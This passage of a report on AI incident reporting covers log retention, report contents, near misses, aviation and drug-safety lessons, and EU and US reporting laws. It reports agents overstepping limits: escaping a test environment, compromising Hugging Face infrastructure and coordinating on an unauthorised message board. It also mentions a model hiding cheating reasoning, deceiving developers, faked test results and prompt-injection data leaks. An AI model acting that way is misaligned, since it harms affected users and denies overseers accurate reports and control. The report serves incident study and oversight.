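| Published exposure figures | None, but they turn counts into rates | Competitors learn how much customers use a product |

### Keeping logs long enough

A user may not notice for months that an agent has deleted a file, and by then the log may be gone. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing by default.

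A policy like this is sensible for privacy, but it creates a selection effect. Suppose an agent fails 1,000 times, a monitor flags 200 of the failures, and the company keeps only flagged logs beyond 30 days. A year later, the archive will contain those 200 failures and none of the other 800. An engineer who studied only the archive would conclude that the monitor had caught every failure.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where failures are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. This helps with risks the company already knows about. To study other risks, it could also keep a random 1% of all logs for a year, which would be 10,000 logs from 1,000,000 agent runs. If engineers later discovered a failure mode that occurs once in 1,000 runs, they could expect to find about ten cases in the sample and estimate when the problem began.

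### What a report on an agent should contain

Ezell and colleagues also propose what an incident report should include so that investigators can test three kinds of explanation: a flaw in the system's design, something in its surroundings, and a mistake in how the agent handled the task. All three may apply if a malicious web page tricks an agent into leaking data. The developer's filter let the text through, the page contained hostile instructions, and the agent mistook them for the user's.

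| Information | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant parts of the log, with private details removed | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including written reasoning, times and session identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, public documentation, and settings needed to repeat the run | Training and design documents, and a record of every change |
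| Tools | Each tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do, and what access it needs | The agent's requests, the tool's replies, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

A 2025 weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot let a specially written email extract private data. Public notices explained what an attacker could do but didn't include the intermediate prompts or the agent's reasoning, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the agent had failed to recognise the hostile instructions or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. These two failures might need different fixes.

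Even a complete log can mislead investigators, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide that reasoning. Investigators should therefore rely more on a model's actions than on its explanation of them.

### Near misses

A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but didn't, perhaps because a user cancelled a command in time. Srivastava and Sah write expected loss as a product:

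**expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average severity of the harm**

Reports of harm cover only failures that got past every safeguard. Near misses are usually more common, so counting them reveals changes sooner. If a company records 4 harmful deletions one year and 2 the next, the fall could easily be due to chance, whereas a fall from 76 near misses to 38 would almost certainly not be.

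Near misses are a good guide to harm only while the safeguards stay the same. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 wrongful deletions a year and users stop 950 of them. The next year, many users switch off the confirmation step, and only 600 of 1,000 attempts are stopped. Near misses fall by 37%, while harmful deletions rise from 50 to 400. A company should therefore record near misses and harm together, and note which safeguard stopped each failure.

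### What aviation and drug safety show

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning other airlines.

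NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for penalizing pilots. NASA's analysts can call the person who filed a report with questions before they remove identifying details. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

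Pilots' incident reports to NASA can explain why a crew misread an instruction, but they can't show how often crews do so, because nobody knows what share of events pilots report. NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how often events occur.

Flight-data recording supplies the missing rates because it covers ordinary flights, whether or not anyone reports a problem. The Flight Safety Foundation's research on abandoned landings found that about 3% to 4% of approaches were unstable (for example, too fast). Airlines generally require pilots to abandon such an approach, but pilots did so in only about 3% of cases. In a million approaches, roughly 29,000 to 39,000 would be unstable and still continue to landing. A pilot who lands safely after an unstable approach has little reason to report it. The recordings couldn't show why pilots continued, so the researchers also surveyed them.

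Drug regulators have added active surveillance to voluntary reports, with researchers searching medical or insurance records for everyone who took a drug, including patients whose doctors reported nothing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received many reports of serious bleeding after it approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010. Doctors may have been less inclined to report bleeding from warfarin, an older blood thinner, because they had long known of that risk.

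The FDA's Mini-Sentinel programme found 1.6 gastrointestinal bleeds per 100,000 days of treatment among new users of dabigatran and 3.5 among new users of warfarin, the opposite of what voluntary reports had suggested. This comparison didn't adjust for differences between the patients. In 2014 the FDA published an adjusted study of more than 134,000 older patients, in which gastrointestinal bleeding was 28% more common with dabigatran but bleeding inside the skull was 66% less common. Active surveillance provided the exposure figures that voluntary reports lacked, but researchers still had to compare similar patients.

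AI developers need both confidential reports from users and staff, which can explain failures, and random audits of logs, which can measure how often failures happen.

### Shared definitions and outside access

Records from different incident databases are hard to combine because the fields and the definitions of an incident vary. Agarwal and Nene found only six fields in common between the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC: an identifier, title, description, date, developer and deployer. The AI Incident Database also recorded who was harmed, while AIAAIC instead recorded the country and sector. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms, but the OECD definition that Agarwal and Nene quote requires actual harm or a violation of rights. A failure that a user stops in time could therefore qualify for the AI Incident Database without meeting the OECD definition.

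Agarwal and Nene recommend standardizing categories and fields and regularly auditing the databases for misclassified entries. Adding the number of uses in the same period would let analysts calculate rates. A company that considers its exact usage secret could publish a range. A range of 1 million to 2 million runs for an agent, for example, would limit the resulting error in the rate to a factor of two.

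Outside reviewers can check whether a company's own account is complete. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) recount in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a contractor from Redwood Research examined the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). The agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

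If reviewers investigate only famous incidents, their sample will have the same biases as news coverage, so they should also choose some cases at random from the company's logs.

### What the law selects for in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models and for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring. Both depend on the term "serious incident". As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), the definition covers:

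- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined. Two companies could reasonably disagree about whether an agent that wipes a small firm's files has caused serious harm to property.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

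Regulators don't yet have a complete count of safety incidents, despite the reporting duty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but Bastians and Herbosch argue that companies may not have to report future incidents.

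Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide, gives the normal deadline as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, shortened to 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most severe or widespread cases. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early-warning system. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version.

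Article 73 applies to few systems for now because the EU has delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the amended law, published by the Council of the EU (2026), systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Early reports will therefore over-represent new and redesigned systems, so they won't be evidence that older systems are safer.

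Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, which could reveal failures that nobody complains about. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the article sets no method for analysing the data. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk (defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage),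 loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade safeguards.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Both states also accept reports from the public, which could reveal incidents that a developer missed or hid.

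According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, a New York report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and a short description, and say whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The last item is useful because an agent can cause harm before its developer releases it. But the list doesn't include the model version, logs, tools or exposure. A regulator would have to ask for most of the information that Ezell and colleagues recommend.

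| Law | Who must report | Failures it is most likely to record | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious harm that the provider has noticed and traced to its model | No duty to publish reports |
| EU, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Serious harm from new or redesigned systems, from December 2027 | No duty to publish reports |
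| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, loss of control, some security breaches and deception | Anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE | Frontier developers | Much the same as in California | No duty to publish individual reports |

None of these laws would cover an ordinary faked test result, and a single user's suicide would probably fall outside the two American ones. EU reports will usually go to the AI Office if the same company built both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model behind it. Otherwise they will go to a national authority. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a duty to combine the reports.

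The AI Office must publish its decisions on companies that break the rules, including their names and any fines. Outsiders may therefore learn more about incidents that involved a breach of the law than about those that didn't.

### Measuring the effect of a new rule

A new reporting duty makes each failure more likely to be recorded, so counts rise even if the failure rate stays the same. A company can measure this increase by applying both the old and new rules to the same cases for a few months.

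In this invented example, staff used to record a wrongful deletion only if it cost a customer more than $1,000. From January they must record every wrongful deletion.

| | December | January |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents under the old rule | 40 | 44 |
| Incidents under the new rule | Not recorded | 130 |

Someone who compared the published totals, 40 and 130, would think that incidents had more than tripled. Under the old rule, they rose by only 10%, which could easily be chance. The size of the break is:

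**break factor = incidents under the new rule ÷ incidents under the old rule, in the same period**

Here the factor is 130 ÷ 44, or about 3.0, with a 95% range of 2.4 to 3.9. An analyst can divide later counts by it to compare them with counts from before January. A longer overlap would narrow the range. The company should also calculate separate factors for different failure modes, since a new rule may affect some much more than others.

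The overlap doesn't capture every effect of the duty. Staff who know about the duty may look harder for deletions, which would raise the count under the old rule too. A company could introduce the duty in a randomly chosen half of its teams first. If the count under the old rule rose only in those teams, better detection would be the likely reason. Random audits are another check, because the duty doesn't affect which cases the auditors draw.

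Regulators can rarely phase in a law at random. They could instead ask companies how many incidents in the previous six months would have met the new threshold. New York could do this for the second half of 2026, although the answers will be too low if companies have deleted their logs.

### Objections

Keeping conversations longer gives hackers and curious employees more to find, and removing names from a conversation doesn't always hide who wrote it. A company can reduce the risk by keeping a small random sample and limiting who can read it. Some loss of privacy remains, so the company should choose the smallest sample that can answer its question.

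**Legal liability.** Lawyers may advise a company not to write down anything a claimant could use in court. The Commission has made clear that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. However, the facts in a report could still help a claimant. A&O Shearman advises companies to keep records robust enough to withstand collective lawsuits by consumers. Aviation's approach is more promising. A regulator could waive penalties for late detection or poor record-keeping when a company reports promptly, while leaving victims free to seek compensation.

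A low reporting threshold could bring in so many trivial reports that serious ones are missed. NASA's aviation safety reporting system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and its analysts screen them all but fully process only a minority. An AI regulator could read every report of serious harm and a random sample of the rest, since a new failure mode may look trivial at first.

**Companies have an incentive not to look for failures.** This is the hardest objection to answer because, as with moderation counts, a company can look worse than a careless rival by searching harder. Suppose one company audits 1,000 conversations and finds 1 failure, while another audits 50,000 and finds 30. The second has found 30 times as many failures, but its estimated rate is lower, at 0.06% instead of 0.1%. Publishing the size of each audit would make this clear. It wouldn't help if a company used lenient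 reviewers, so outsiders should recheck some of the conversations. Similarly, an open letter that Uuk summarises argues that the most demanding duties under European law rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them.

### A minimum programme

A developer should start with the steps it can't take later, such as keeping logs, because it can review old logs next year only if it has kept them.

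1. Store agent logs where the agent can't delete them, and keep a random sample for at least a year.
2. Count uses by product, task and model version, and record the date of every change to a model, monitor or reporting rule.
3. Audit a random sample every month, including conversations that nobody flagged.
4. Give users and staff a confidential way to report failures and near misses, and keep "cause unknown" as a category.
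5. Write up serious incidents with the details that Ezell and colleagues recommend.
6. Let outside reviewers repeat part of the audit and choose their own cases.
7. Publish the failure rates, with the number of cases reviewed and the range of uncertainty.

A regulator should settle its definitions first, because changing them later would break the series.

1. Define incidents and near misses, and require the same fields from every company.
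2. Collect exposure figures for the same products and periods as the incidents.
3. Test the new form alongside existing records before the duty begins.
4. Open a confidential channel, run by a body that can't punish the people who use it.
5. Require random audits, and send independent experts to recheck some of them. The AI Office can already appoint such experts and order companies to retain data for the systems it supervises.
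6. Publish anonymised reports and totals, marking every date on which the rules changed.
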